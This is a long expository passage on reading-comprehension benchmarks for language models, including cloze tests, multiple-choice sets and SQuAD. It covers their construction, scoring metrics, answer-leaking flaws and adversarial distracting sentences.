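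In one item, Mr. Baxter warns a new teacher, Esther, that a Mr. Cropper opposes female teachers and will make trouble for her. She then meets Cropper, who is charming. Sentence 21 is "She thought that Mr. ___ had exaggerated matters a little." Both Baxter and Cropper fit the grammar and collocation, so only someone who has followed the story knows that the answer is Baxter.

Hill and colleagues made separate sets of items for names, common nouns, verbs and prepositions. They gave a tenth of the test items to 15 native speakers, some of whom saw only the last sentence and others the whole text. The table compares the speakers' percentages of correct answers with those of an LSTM, the standard type of neural language model at the time.

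| Deleted word | People, last sentence only | People, whole text | LSTM, last sentence only | LSTM, whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 52.0 | 81.6 | 40.8 | 41.8 |
| Common noun | 64.4 | 81.6 | 54.1 | 56.0 |
| Verb | 71.6 | 82.8 | 81.3 | 81.8 |
| Preposition | 67.6 | 70.8 | 80.2 | 79.1 |

Having the story raised people's accuracy by 30 points when the missing word was a name, but by only 3 points when it was a preposition. It made almost no difference to the LSTM's accuracy on any type of word. If Hill and colleagues had deleted only verbs and prepositions, the LSTM would have averaged 80% and people 77%, and the test would have suggested that machines read children's books better than people do. On names and nouns alone, the LSTM averaged 49% and people 82%.

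Hill and colleagues suspect that people did worse on prepositions because several options were often acceptable and people preferred a less common one. If so, these items reward a model for matching the author's usual word choices. The best model for names reached 66.6% by storing short stretches of text around each mention of a candidate. The same model scored only 69.0% on verbs, where the LSTM was strong.

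Even the items about names have a weakness. Onishi and colleagues point out that the last sentence continues the story instead of summarising it, and stories contain surprises. A reader may understand all 20 sentences and still be unable to predict what comes next.

### Words people can guess only from the whole passage

In *The LAMBADA dataset*, Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016) raise two objections to the Children's Book Test, based on a check that Hill and colleagues had made on a sample. Many of the words that people could guess from the whole text they could also guess from the last sentence alone, and they could not guess about a fifth of the words even with the whole text. Paperno and colleagues therefore tested every LAMBADA item on people first.

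LAMBADA uses passages from unpublished novels, each with a context averaging 4.6 sentences, followed by a sentence whose last word is missing. It first excluded every passage in which any of four language models gave the missing word a probability of 0.00175 or more. One person then tried to guess the word from the whole passage, and if that person was right, a second person tried. If both succeeded, up to ten more people saw only the last sentence and had three guesses each. The passage entered the dataset only if all ten failed. About one in 25 of the passages shown to people met these conditions, and each accepted passage cost an average of $1.24. The finished dataset has 10,022 passages.

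In one passage, a couple talk about how frightened they were of losing their baby, although the pregnancy wasn't planned. The last sentence is "Do you honestly think that I would want you to have a ___?" and the missing word is "miscarriage". Without the earlier dialogue, the sentence could end in many ways.

The filter left mostly names (48% of the answers) and common nouns (37%). Only 7.7% are verbs, since people could often guess common verbs like "ask" or "call" from the last sentence alone. The answer also occurs somewhere in the passage in more than 80% of the items, compared with less than 15% before filtering. The test therefore largely measures whether a reader can keep track of who and what a scene is about. Paperno and colleagues think people may find this easier than following a sequence of events, which would explain why items about events dropped out.

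The language models of 2016 scored between 0% and 0.1% on LAMBADA. Picking a random capitalised word from the passage, which is likely to be a name, scored 7.3%. On unfiltered passages from the same novels, the best model guessed 21.9% of the missing words correctly. Paperno and colleagues admit that such models were bound to fail on LAMBADA, because similar models had helped select its items. The near-zero scores are therefore weak evidence of how far the models were from reading. They are also long out of date, since these models were trained on 203 million words and Olmo 3 on some 20,000 times as much text.

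### Blanks chosen by teachers

*Large-scale Cloze Test Dataset Created by Teachers* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2017) introduced CLOTH, a set of 99,433 questions from English tests for Chinese middle and high schools. Each blank has four options. Teachers chose the blanks as part of their job, whereas LAMBADA's creators paid people to find good ones.

A story about a secretary called Nancy, who finds flowers on her desk every Monday, has 17 blanks. One blank tests grammar, where Nancy sees a notebook "which ___", followed by a quotation, and the options include "said", "written" and "printed". In another, she finds a bunch of something on her desk, and the options are keys, grapes, flowers and bananas. All four go with "bunch", so the reader has to notice later that someone has sent her flowers. Two sentences on, the options for "She ___ them and they were sweet" include "smelled" and "ate",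 and the choice depends on what "them" refers to.

Workers hired by Xie and colleagues classified 3,000 of the questions. They found that 26.5% test grammar and another 50.3% ask for content words that can be determined from the same sentence. In 4.4%, the answer repeats or paraphrases a word elsewhere in the passage, and 18.0% require combining several sentences. That 18.0% is far more than the 2% that Chen and colleagues found for CNN, but about three quarters of the questions still require only a single sentence.

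People scored 85.9% with the whole passage and 71.3% when they saw only the sentence with the blank. A language model trained on a billion words scored 69.5% with that one sentence and 70.7% with three. Xie and colleagues conclude that the model had nearly mastered short contexts and could not reason over long ones. The first conclusion is fair as a comparison with people, but their experiment is weak evidence for the second, because the model never saw more than three sentences of the passage and had learned from separate sentences.

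To test whether the teachers' work mattered, Xie and colleagues also put blanks at random positions in the same passages, with random words as wrong options. A small network scored 81.5% when trained and tested on these automatic items, and 48.4% when trained and tested on the teachers' items. Because the wrong options changed along with the blanks, the gap does not show that teachers pick harder blanks. For example, "a bunch of ___" becomes easy wherever it appears in the story if random words replace the wrong options keys, grapes and bananas.

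### Abstract words and prompted models

Developers now train language models to restore missing words, as well as testing them on it. BERT (2018) learned by filling in the 15% of tokens that its developers had hidden at random, which is close to Taylor's procedure on a much larger scale. Models that write text learn to predict the next word, which is also the task in LAMBADA.

In ReCAM, a 2021 dataset, the missing word is always abstract. In one part of the dataset, the words refer to things nobody can perceive directly, such as "economy", and in another they are general terms, such as "vertebrate" as opposed to "monkey". As in CNN/Daily Mail, the model reads a news article and fills a blank in a summary, but it chooses from five options, none of which is a name. Alhazmi and Jiang (2026) used ReCAM in *LLMs Struggle with Abstract Meaning Comprehension More Than Expected*. They considered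 scoring each option separately in the blank but worried that this would favour common words, so they showed their models all the options and asked for the number of the right one.

On the part of ReCAM about imperceptible things, where random guessing would score 20%, GPT-4o scored 64.4% with no solved examples. The best prompted model, Google's Gemma 2 9B, scored 73.6% with two examples. ELECTRA, an older and much smaller model that Alhazmi and Jiang trained on ReCAM's own items, scored 85.9%, or just under 90% with an extra component they designed. The best system in the original 2021 competition reached 95.1%.

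Alhazmi and Jiang interpret this as a failure of large language models to understand abstract meaning, but the evidence is thin. ELECTRA was trained on over 3,000 ReCAM items, while the prompted models were given at most two, so ELECTRA could learn patterns that the items share. RoBERTa had the same training but scored only 64.5%, about the same as GPT-4o without it. ELECTRA may have had a special advantage because it was originally trained to spot words that another model had swapped into a text, which is similar to rejecting wrong options.

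The prompted models also had to reply with a single digit, so they couldn't reason in writing first. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 20.9%, almost the same as guessing, more likely because it had trouble with the prompt than because it couldn't read the articles at all. None of the models is newer than 2024, so the results don't show how well current models perform.

Some gold answers are also disputable. The example Alhazmi and Jiang print is a headline about the economic policy of Japan's prime minister Shinzo Abe, "Abenomics: The ___ and the risks". The article describes the policy's aims, and the gold answer is "objectives". But "chances" is also an option and goes at least as well with "risks".

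## Multiple-choice benchmarks: what the options give away

In one RACE story, a young Englishwoman called Alice hands a letter back to the mailman, saying she can't afford the postage, which in those days the receiver had to pay. A gentleman pays it for her. She then admits that she never needed the letter, because her fiancé had promised to put signs on the envelope, and she had already learned from them that he was well and had found work. One question is why she handed the letter back. The options are that she didn't know whose letter it was, that she had no money, that she didn't want to open it, and that she already knew what was in it. The last is the gold answer, though the second is the reason she gave the mailman.

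This question would be hard to use in a span benchmark because the passage text that most resembles an answer is Alice's excuse. In a free-form benchmark, a model could word her real reason in many ways, and someone would have to judge each answer. With multiple-choice options, a program only has to compare the chosen letter with the key.

Options also allow questions about a whole text or its tone. Lai, Xie and colleagues (2017) believed that *RACE* was the first large dataset with questions about a passage's main idea or its author's attitude. In one example, the passage says that many people "optimistically thought" industry awards would lead to quieter appliances. The reader must decide whether the author's attitude to the awards is suspicious, positive, enthusiastic or indifferent, and the main clue is probably the word "optimistically".

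Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) used multiple choice for *QuALITY*, a set of questions about long stories and articles, because they doubted that automatic measures could score written answers fairly. In a sample of 500 of their questions, 31% ask for a reason and 28% call for interpretation. In *The Belebele Benchmark*, Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues (2023) wanted the same test in 122 language variants, so they avoided span answers, which are sensitive to how each language forms words.

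The drawback of multiple choice is that the gold answer is among the options. Another question about Alice's story is who thought of using stamps, and the options are the government, Sir Rowland Hill, Alice Brown and Tom. Anyone who knows some postal history can answer without reading the story, and anyone who doesn't can still pick the only name that sounds like a historical figure.

### Correcting for guessing

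Suppose a model knows the answers to a share p of the items and guesses blindly among k options on the rest. Its accuracy is then

a = p + (1 − p)/k,

and solving for p gives

p = (ka − 1)/(k − 1).

A score of 70% on four-option items implies that the model can answer (4 × 0.70 − 1)/3, or 60%, of them without guessing. It guesses on the other 40% and gets a quarter of those right, which adds the remaining 10 points.

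The calculation changes if some options are easy to rule out. Liusie, Raina and Gales (2022), in *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, quote an item from RACE++, a version of RACE with extra college-level questions. It asks for the name of Mina's sister and offers Sue, Emma, Jenny and David. A reader can reject David without the passage because it is usually a man's name. If every item had one distractor (a wrong option) this weak, k would in effect be 3, and the same 70% would imply only (3 × 0.70 − 1)/2, or 55%, known. With two weak distractors per item, it would imply 40%.

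The formula treats knowledge as all or nothing, although a reader is often torn between two options. Liusie and colleagues therefore measure how much a model can narrow the options down without the passage. They train it on questions and options only, take the probability P(y) it gives to each option y, and compute an effective number of options,

N = 2^H, where H = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y).

If all four options get 25%, N is 4. If David gets 0% and the other three get a third each, N is 3. If one option gets 70% and the other three get 10% each, N is about 2.6.

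To check the measure on people, Liusie and colleagues had three graduate students answer RACE++ questions without the passages. The students got 92% right on the 100 questions with the lowest N and 32% on the 100 with the highest. An exam writer could use such a model to find items needing better distractors.

### Who writes the wrong options

For MCTest, Richardson paid crowdworkers $2.50 to write a children's story and four questions with four options each. If only one option occurs in the story, that option must be right, so he asked the workers to use words from the story in the wrong options too. For the second, larger batch of 500 stories, the submission form accepted a question only if the right answer did not occur in the story or at least two of the wrong options did.

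This rule blocks only one shortcut. For example, one question asks for the name of a misbehaving turtle, and the options are Fries, Pudding, James and Jane. All four words occur in the story, but someone who hasn't read it will probably choose between James and Jane, although a turtle in a children's story could well be called Pudding.

The workers also had to write at least two questions per story that needed more than one sentence to answer, a rule meant to make word matching fail. Richardson's baseline program pools the words of the question and one option, slides a window along the story, and finds where the window contains the most of these words, giving rare words more weight. It also subtracts points if the option's words are far from the question's words in the story. On the 500 stories, the program scored 60.4% on single-sentence questions and 55.5% on the others, a drop of only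 about five points. People scored about 97%.

The questions in RACE come from English exams that Chinese teachers wrote for students aged 12 to 18. Lai and colleagues downloaded 519,878 questions from three websites and kept 97,687. They removed duplicates, questions without exactly four options, and questions that relied on pictures or underlining. None of these filters checked the quality of the distractors.

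The exams do require more reading than the automatic cloze items in CNN/Daily Mail. Crowdworkers labelled 25.8% of RACE questions as needing information from several sentences, compared with the 2% that Chen and colleagues found for CNN. The workers labelled only 5.8% as ambiguous or unanswerable, which is probably too low. Berzak, Malmaud and Levy (2020), in *STARC*, asked three people directly whether each of 648 RACE questions had exactly one right answer, and all three said no for 18.3% of them. Careful readers in a laboratory scored 84.7% on RACE. The language model RoBERTa had already reached 82.9%, so by 2020 RACE had little room left to measure further progress.

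Berzak and colleagues proposed giving each option a fixed role, and applied this scheme to newspaper articles in a dataset called OneStopQA. One paragraph is about how Bolivia's exemption from an international drug convention lets its indigenous people chew coca leaves. The question is what the convention's purpose was.

- Option A is correct and usually avoids the passage's own wording. Here it is regulating international drugs policy.
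- Option B is a plausible misreading of the part that contains the answer. Here it is discussing whether indigenous Bolivians may chew coca.
- Option C draws on another part of the passage. Here it is discussing the legal status of Bolivia's constitution.
- Option D sounds plausible but has no support in the passage. Here it is negotiating extradition agreements for drug traffickers.

Because each option has a fixed role, a wrong answer shows what kind of mistake the reader made. Crowdworkers chose B in 10.3% of cases, C in 6.8% and D in 2.2%, and RoBERTa's errors came in the same order. Most of the errors were therefore the kind expected from readers who found the right place in the text but misunderstood it. Before finishing the set, Berzak and colleagues had 32 people guess each answer without the paragraph, and marked for revision any question that more than 60% of them guessed correctly.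 All this work produced only 486 questions, each of which fits three versions of its paragraph at different levels of difficulty.

For QuALITY, Pang and colleagues hired 22 writers, most with a background in literature or teaching. The writers read whole texts, about 5,000 tokens long on average, and wrote ten questions on each. Five other people then had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more seconds to answer. If most of them answered incorrectly, but most readers without a time limit answered correctly, the question counted as hard and its writer received a bonus. Half of the 6,737 questions are hard in this sense. Each question cost $9.10, compared with about $1 for MCTest.

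It is less clear what makes these questions hard. Readers judged that 26.1% of the hard questions and 21.7% of the easy ones need at least a third of the text. *L-Eval* (2023), a collection of long-text tests that reused 202 of the questions, reports that extracted paragraphs are enough to answer most questions in QuALITY. Pang and colleagues gave models excerpts chosen with the help of the gold answer, and took the best model's score, still 15 points below people's, as evidence that the questions require the full text. But these were models from 2021, and they could have failed even with the right paragraph in front of them. Many of the hard questions may be hard only because readers had 40 seconds to find one paragraph.

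Belebele has 900 questions on 488 short passages. The questions were written in English and then translated by hand into the other languages. One passage describes how flying helps insects find food and mates, and how folding back their wings gives them more places to hide. The question is what the folding increases, and the options are food supply, hiding spaces, finding mates and flight speed. The passage also mentions food, mates and flying, so a reader can't find the answer just by looking for an option that shares a word with the passage.

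Bandarkar and colleagues also tested the items statistically, for example by checking whether right and wrong options differ in how many words they share with the passage. They discarded about 20% of the final batch. A simple classifier that used only word counts then scored 28% on Belebele, close to the chance level of 25%, compared with 44% on MCTest. This is good evidence that the wording does not give the answers away. Some questions might still be answerable from general knowledge, which a word-counting classifier does not have.

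Every language has the same questions, so a difference in scores between languages can't come from one test having harder questions. In 2023 the language model Llama 2 70B scored 90.9% in English and averaged 47.7% in the other languages. Bandarkar and colleagues warn that awkward translations may cause part of such a gap. *MultiWikiQA* (2025), a span benchmark in more than 300 languages, lists Belebele's small number of items and short passages, about 500 characters, as further limits. Requiring a model to answer with a letter can also lower its score. In *Arkios* (2026), a small English-Nepali model performed at chance in both languages when it had to choose a letter, but reached 31% in Nepali and 39% in English when its developers scored the text of the options.

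### Answering without the passage

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests*, trained ELECTRA on RACE++ twice, once with the passages and once without. It scored 86.8% with them and 59.1% without. Others have run the same comparison on several reading tests. The table gives accuracy in percent, and its last column shows how much of the above-chance score remains without the passage.

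| Set | Options | With passage | Without passage | Share kept | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OneStopQA | 4 | 86.0 | 37.2 | 20% | Berzak and colleagues |
| DREAM (dialogues) | 3 | 86.0 | 46.1 | 24% | Raina and colleagues |
| RACE | 4 | 82.9 | 47.1 | 38% | Berzak and colleagues |
| RACE++ | 4 | 86.8 | 59.1 | 55% | Raina and colleagues |
| ReClor (logical reasoning) | 4 | 69.8 | 51.8 | 60% | Liusie and colleagues |
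| QuALITY | 4 | 55.4 | 43.3 | 60% | Pang and colleagues |
| CosmosQA (common sense) | 4 | 84.5 | 68.5 | 73% | Liusie and colleagues |

These figures depend on the model as well as the test. RACE and RACE++ mostly contain the same questions, but ELECTRA did 12 points better than RoBERTa at guessing the answers. A current model has far more stored knowledge than either and would probably guess better still. QuALITY's share is high because the best model of 2021 scored low even with the passage. It read only 300 words of excerpts from each text and gained little from them. The DREAM figure may be too low, because that system was trained on RACE++ and could not learn the habits of DREAM's question writers.

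Such habits explain part of the above-chance accuracy that models keep without the passage, and general knowledge explains another part. Liusie and colleagues tried to separate the two by training a model without passages on RACE++ and testing it on CosmosQA. It scored 54.0%, while a model trained on CosmosQA itself scored 68.5%. About two thirds of the above-chance score therefore carried over, which suggests that this share came from knowledge or common sense. For ReClor the share was a little over a third, so most of the above-chance score there probably came from patterns peculiar to that dataset.

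People can also guess, though less well. Without the passages, Berzak and colleagues' crowdworkers got about 39% right on RACE and 32% on OneStopQA. They and RoBERTa both answered 18% of the RACE questions correctly, as expected if their successes were unrelated (0.39 × 0.47 is about 0.18). Berzak and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa relied on statistical patterns from its training that people can't easily see. The 92% scored by Liusie and colleagues' graduate students seems to conflict with this, but they were tested on only the 100 questions, out of more than 5,000, where the model could narrow the options down most. Common sense may be enough to answer those.

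Questions written by professional examiners have the same problem. *Analysis of the Cambridge Multiple-Choice Questions Reading Dataset* (2023) covers English exams at four levels, and a model without the passages scored between 49% and 51% on each of them. With the passages, its score fell from 90.4% at the lowest level to 56.9% at the second highest. The paper interprets the steady score without passages as evidence that the harder exams are harder to read, which is reasonable. But at the second-highest level the passage added less than six points, so the score there is weak evidence of how well the model reads.

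One dataset that Raina and colleagues tested has transcripts of 200 speeches on 50 controversial topics, and the question is whether the speaker is for or against. Each topic has equal numbers of speeches on both sides, so guessing from the question alone scores exactly at chance. Even so, a model scored almost as well with the first fifth of each transcript (64.5%) as with the full input (65.0%).

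Another approach is to ask about events too recent for anyone to know about already. For *OKBench* (2025), a program writes multiple-choice questions from fresh news articles. Annotators answered 10% of a sample of these questions correctly before reading the articles and 100% afterwards.

### Answering from the options alone

RoBERTa scored 40.0% on RACE when given only the answer options and 47.1% when also given the question, so most of its score without the passage was available from the options alone. On OneStopQA, it scored 34.7% with only the options.

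Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, ran this test on benchmarks that developers of current models use. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone. It scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%. Both benchmarks contain exam questions on many subjects, without passages, so the results concern multiple choice in general rather than reading.

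Corrected for guessing, the two scores are 19% and 34%. MMLU-Pro expanded MMLU's four options to ten to make the test harder, using GPT-4 Turbo to write the new ones. This lowered the chance level but apparently made the right answers easier to recognise. Chandak and colleagues suspect that distractors written by language models make the problem worse. They propose dropping the options and having a second model compare written answers with the gold answer.

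A trained classifier can show that the options contain clues, but not that other models use them. Chandak and colleagues concede this, citing a 2024 paper by Balepur and Rudinger. A model that can answer the question doesn't need the clues. Chandak and colleagues also trained their classifier on many items from the same benchmark, so it learned which kinds of option tend to be right, whereas developers normally test a model by prompting it without this training. Given only the options, Qwen3-4B scored 41% on MMLU-Pro with the training and 23% with prompting alone.

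Balepur and various co-authors have also argued that models can sometimes answer correctly without seeing the question by legitimate means. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an item whose options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could pick the can because it is the only drink, which would be a shortcut. It could also infer that the question is probably about recycling and answer that, which takes much the same knowledge as the original item.

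This defence suits tests of knowledge better than tests of reading. A model that infers from the option "Sir Rowland Hill" that the question is about the origin of stamps, then answers from memory, has shown some knowledge of history. But RACE is supposed to test reading, and the model has answered without reading the story about Alice.

### Auditing and repairing the items

Balepur and colleagues built a tool that uses language models to look for three kinds of flaw in multiple-choice items. They applied it to 12 benchmarks, none of which tests passage reading. To find shortcuts, they had three strong models choose an answer from the options alone and then guess the question. An item counted as having a shortcut only if the answer was right and the guessed question did not match the real one. The tool also searched the web for copies of each item and checked each item against 19 rules that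 educators use, such as requiring all distractors to be plausible and only one option to be correct.

The first check greatly reduced the apparent number of shortcuts. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the models answered 83% of the items from the options alone, but only 6% counted as shortcuts. Some of that reduction may be due to models remembering questions from training instead of inferring them, since the tool found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online.

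Badly written items were more common than items with shortcuts and affected the scores more. Ten models averaged 75% on items that broke at least two of the writing rules and 83% on the others. Removing the badly written items moved some models up or down the ranking by as many as two places, while removing the shortcut items did not change the ranking. Items from school and university exams had fewer writing errors than those written by crowdworkers or generated by programs, though more of the exam items could be found online.

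The individual percentages are rough. On the writing rules, the best single model agreed with a human annotator in 82% of cases, but a model that never reported an error would have agreed in 74%.

The audit also covered benchmarks that others had repaired. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a text. The share of items with more than one correct option fell from 18% in HellaSwag to 4% in GoldenSwag, but the share with grammatical mismatches between question and options rose from 68% to 79%. The options-only classifier of Chandak and colleagues did better on GoldenSwag (93%) than on HellaSwag (87%), although the repair was supposed to make such guessing harder.

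In MMLU-Pro, the share of items with implausible distractors rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with a "wrong" option that is actually right rose from 10% to 22%. One question asks how much an element's atomic number changes when it emits certain particles. The gold answer is "zero", and one distractor from the language model is "does not change". The ten models averaged 79% on MMLU and 63% on MMLU-Pro, and some of that drop must come from items like this one, where a model can choose a correct option and still be marked wrong.

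Balepur and colleagues then gave three recent models some TruthfulQA items with a list of the errors in each, and asked for corrected versions. The share of items with two or more errors fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, depending on the model. More than half of the rewritten items contained a new error.

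## Span answers: copying the answer out of the passage

Nobody has to write wrong options for a span benchmark. SQuAD's annotators only had to write a question and highlight the answer in the passage, which helps explain why SQuAD is so much larger than MCTest.

### Making SQuAD

Rajpurkar and colleagues drew 536 articles at random from the 10,000 English Wikipedia articles with the highest PageRank, a measure based on the links between pages. After dropping pictures, tables and paragraphs under 500 characters, they had 23,215 paragraphs. Crowdworkers earned $9 an hour and spent about four minutes on each paragraph. The researchers encouraged them to ask hard questions, told them to highlight the smallest part of the paragraph that answered each one, and blocked copying and pasting of the text on the web page.

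The workers still borrowed many of the paragraph's words. *Learning to Ask* (2017), a paper on generating questions automatically, compared SQuAD's questions with the sentences that contain their answers. In most pairs, the shared words, leaving out very common ones, made up over half of the question. About 6.67% of the pairs shared no such words, mostly because of errors in SQuAD's recorded answer positions. People who ask a question before seeing any passage can't borrow words from it.

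For the development and test questions, other workers then read the paragraph and the questions and highlighted the shortest answer they could find. These questions normally have at least three answers each, and a model gets credit for matching any of them. For 2.6% of the questions, at least one of these workers found no answer in the paragraph.

Rajpurkar and colleagues also used the extra answers to measure human performance. They scored the second answer to each question against the others, as they would score a model's answer.

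### Predicting a start and an end

Most models built for SQuAD do not write an answer. They choose the word where it starts and the word where it ends. Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, describe a typical version. Their network, FastQA, turns each word of the passage into a list of numbers that reflects the word and its surroundings, and does the same for the question. It then gives every word a probability of being the start and, once it has a start, gives every word a probability of being the end. The probability of the whole span is the product,

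p(s, e) = p(s) × p(e|s),

where s is the position of the first word and e that of the last.

Another question on the precipitation paragraph asks where droplets collide with ice crystals. The gold answer is "within a cloud". Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 to starting at "via", a few words earlier, and 0.4 to starting at "within". If the best end has a probability of 0.5 for the span starting at "via" and 0.9 for the one starting at "within", the products are 0.25 and 0.36. The model should then answer "within a cloud", even though "via" was the more likely start. To catch such cases, FastQA keeps the five most likely starts and finds an end for each.

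With this method, a model reading a 120-word passage chooses among 120 starts and 120 ends instead of scoring all 7,260 spans separately. The method also ensures that the answer comes from the passage. A prompted language model has no such restriction and may rephrase the answer or put it in a full sentence, which affects scoring.

### Exact match and token F1

Exact match, one of SQuAD's two metrics, gives a model one point if its answer is identical to a gold answer and zero otherwise. Before comparing them, the scoring program converts both answers to lower case and removes punctuation and articles (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026).

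Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It treats both answers as unordered collections of words and combines two fractions. Precision is the share of the model's words that are in the gold answer, and recall is the share of the gold answer's words that are in the model's. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is the same as

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the model's answer + words in the gold answer).

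Suppose the gold answer is "Chicago Bears" and the model answers "Chicago Bears in 1985". Two of the model's four words are in the gold answer, so precision is 0.5. Both gold words are in the model's answer, so recall is 1. F1 is 2 × 2 / (4 + 2), or 0.67, and exact match is 0. Other answers to the same question would score as follows.

| Model's answer | Exact match | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
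| The Chicago Bears | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicago Bears in 1985 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Bears | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Chicago Bulls | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last answer names the wrong team in the wrong sport and still gets half credit. If a question has several gold answers, the program keeps the highest F1. The benchmark's score is the average over all questions.

People also lose points under these rules. On the first release of SQuAD, they scored 77.0 on exact match and 86.8 on F1. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that the mismatches mostly came from optional words. For example, one worker highlighted "monsoon trough" and another highlighted "movement of the monsoon trough", a pair that gets an F1 of 0.67. In the revised version, SQuAD 1.1, the human scores are 82.3 and 91.2.

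Exact match understates models' accuracy for the same reason. Min, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents*, looked at 50 answers from a strong model of the time that were wrong by exact match, and judged 29 of them correct.

Extra gold answers don't help a model that paraphrases correctly if they are all cut from the same words. *SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) quotes a passage that mentions "a round trip through all sites in Milan" and limits its length to 10 km. The three gold answers are longer or shorter pieces of that sentence. A model that answered "finding a round trip of at most 10 km visiting every site in Milan" would be right but score zero on exact match.

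### A phrase of the right type near the right words

Requiring a span limits the questions a benchmark can include, because the answer must appear in the passage in one piece. Cui, Hu and Hu (2021), in *ListReader*, give the example of how to remove a rusted screw. The methods in their passage are soaking it in rust remover, putting cola on it and hitting it with a hammer, with explanations in between, so no single span covers them all without including the explanations. On the how-to pages that Cui and colleagues collected, an answer had 7.4 separate parts on average.

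SQuAD's questions therefore tend to be about facts that fit into a short phrase. Dates and other numbers make up 19.8% of the answers in its development set, and names another 32.6%. The question often indicates which of these to look for, and a paragraph may contain only a few candidates. Rajpurkar and colleagues' first model, a classifier with hand-made features, scored an F1 of 72.1 on dates but only 31.2 on verb phrases such as "returned to Earth", while people scored 93.9 and 82.4.

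SQuAD also guarantees that the passage contains an answer, so a model can succeed by picking the most likely candidate without checking whether it answers the question.

Weissenborn and colleagues proposed a simple rule for picking an answer: choose a phrase of the expected answer type that is close to words from the question. One of their example questions is when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church. In the passage, one sentence describes building activity at many palaces and churches, and the next lists three buildings with their dates. A person has to connect the two sentences, but the rule needs only the second. Because the question begins with "when", the rule calls for a date, and the one right after the church's name is 1688–1692, the gold answer.

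To test how well the rule could perform, they built a model around it. The model scores every span of up to ten words by adding a score for how well the span fits the question's type to a score for how many of the question's words are within 5, 10 and 20 words of the span. It ignores word order almost entirely, yet its F1 was 56.2, compared with 51.0 for Rajpurkar and colleagues' classifier, which had 180 million features.

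FastQA, which takes word order into account, did much better. A standard recurrent network scored 58.2, and the score rose to 71.8 when Weissenborn and colleagues marked each passage word that also occurs in the question. With a few more additions, the system reached 77.1 on the test set, less than a point behind the best single system on the leaderboard when they submitted it at the end of 2016. FastQA had none of the elaborate components that many competing systems used to compare question and passage word by word.

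The rule covered 44 of the 50 correct answers they examined. That doesn't prove that FastQA followed the rule, since a careful reader would also answer 1688–1692. Its mistakes are better evidence, and about 35 of 55 came directly from applying the rule. For instance, when asked which religion the Yuan discouraged to support Buddhism, FastQA picked "Tibetan", from a mention of Tibetan Buddhism, instead of the gold answer, "Taoism".

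Rajpurkar and colleagues sorted 192 questions by the reasoning they require. In 64.1%, the question and the answer sentence have different grammatical structures, and in 13.6% the reader has to combine several sentences. These labels describe how a person might work out the answer, but as the church question shows, a model may get the same answer without those steps.

### How much of the passage matters

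Min and colleagues asked how many sentences a person needs to answer a SQuAD question. In their sample of 50 questions, 45 needed only one sentence, three needed two, and one needed more. The remaining question could not be answered from the paragraph because it required knowing that Charles Dickens was an English Victorian author.

They then trained and tested a model on only the sentence containing the answer. It scored an F1 of 85.1, compared with 83.1 for the same model given whole paragraphs, so the other sentences lowered its score more than they raised it.

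This setup gives the model some help, since finding the right sentence is part of the task, but finding it is fairly easy. SQuAD paragraphs average five sentences. Choosing the sentence with the most similar wording to the question, with rare words counting for more, was right 81.2% of the time, and a trained sentence selector was right 91.2% of the time. SQuAD is therefore mostly a test of reading single sentences.

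Models can also learn to rely on where answers appear in the passage. In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained BERT on only the 28,263 of SQuAD's 87,599 training questions that have their answer in the first sentence. This model scored an F1 of 37.48 on the full development set, compared with 85.06 for BERT trained on an equally large random sample. The first model still scored 85.81 on questions with answers in the first sentence, but only 12.12 on the others. Shuffling the sentences of its training passages raised its overall score to 81.90, so the low score was due to the position of the training answers rather than to the questions themselves.

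Ko and colleagues created this bias on purpose, and the ordinary SQuAD training set doesn't seem to cause it. After training on the full set, BERT scored 88.68 on questions answered in the first sentence and 88.61 on the rest. Other datasets could still cause the bias, and test scores would hide it if the test questions were as lopsided as the training questions. On such a test, the biased model would have scored about 86.

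### Adding a distracting sentence

If a model looks for the right type of phrase near words from the question, a sentence that offers such a phrase but doesn't answer the question should mislead it. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested this by adding one sentence to the end of each paragraph. One question asks which ABC division handles domestic television distribution. They made the sentence in four steps:

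1. Change words in the question so that it asks about something else. ABC becomes NBC and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. Take a made-up answer of the same grammatical type as the real one, here "Central Park".
3. Combine the two by rule into "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have crowdworkers correct the grammar, and have others reject any sentence that is ungrammatical or contradicts the gold answer.

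The last step produced up to five versions of each sentence. Jia and Liang tried them all on the model and kept the one that produced the worst answer. The average F1 of sixteen published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. When the four models they studied most closely changed from a right answer to a wrong one, 96.6% of the wrong answers came from the added sentence.

People's scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but this drop exaggerates how much the sentences confused them, because the procedure counts the worst of five attempts at each question and people will get some wrong by accident. With one sentence chosen at random, people scored 89.2 and the sixteen models averaged about 47. This version is the fairer comparison, and the models still lost almost 30 points.

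The models stayed correct more often when the question repeated a phrase from the original paragraph. For one of them, a combination of several BiDAF networks, the question and paragraph shared a run of four words in 41.5% of the cases where the model stayed correct, but in only 21.0% of those where it failed. This fits the idea that the models were comparing how closely each sentence matched the question. The added sentence didn't have to make sense. With ten words chosen by trial and error to mislead a particular model, many of them taken from the question, the average F1 of four models fell to 6.7.

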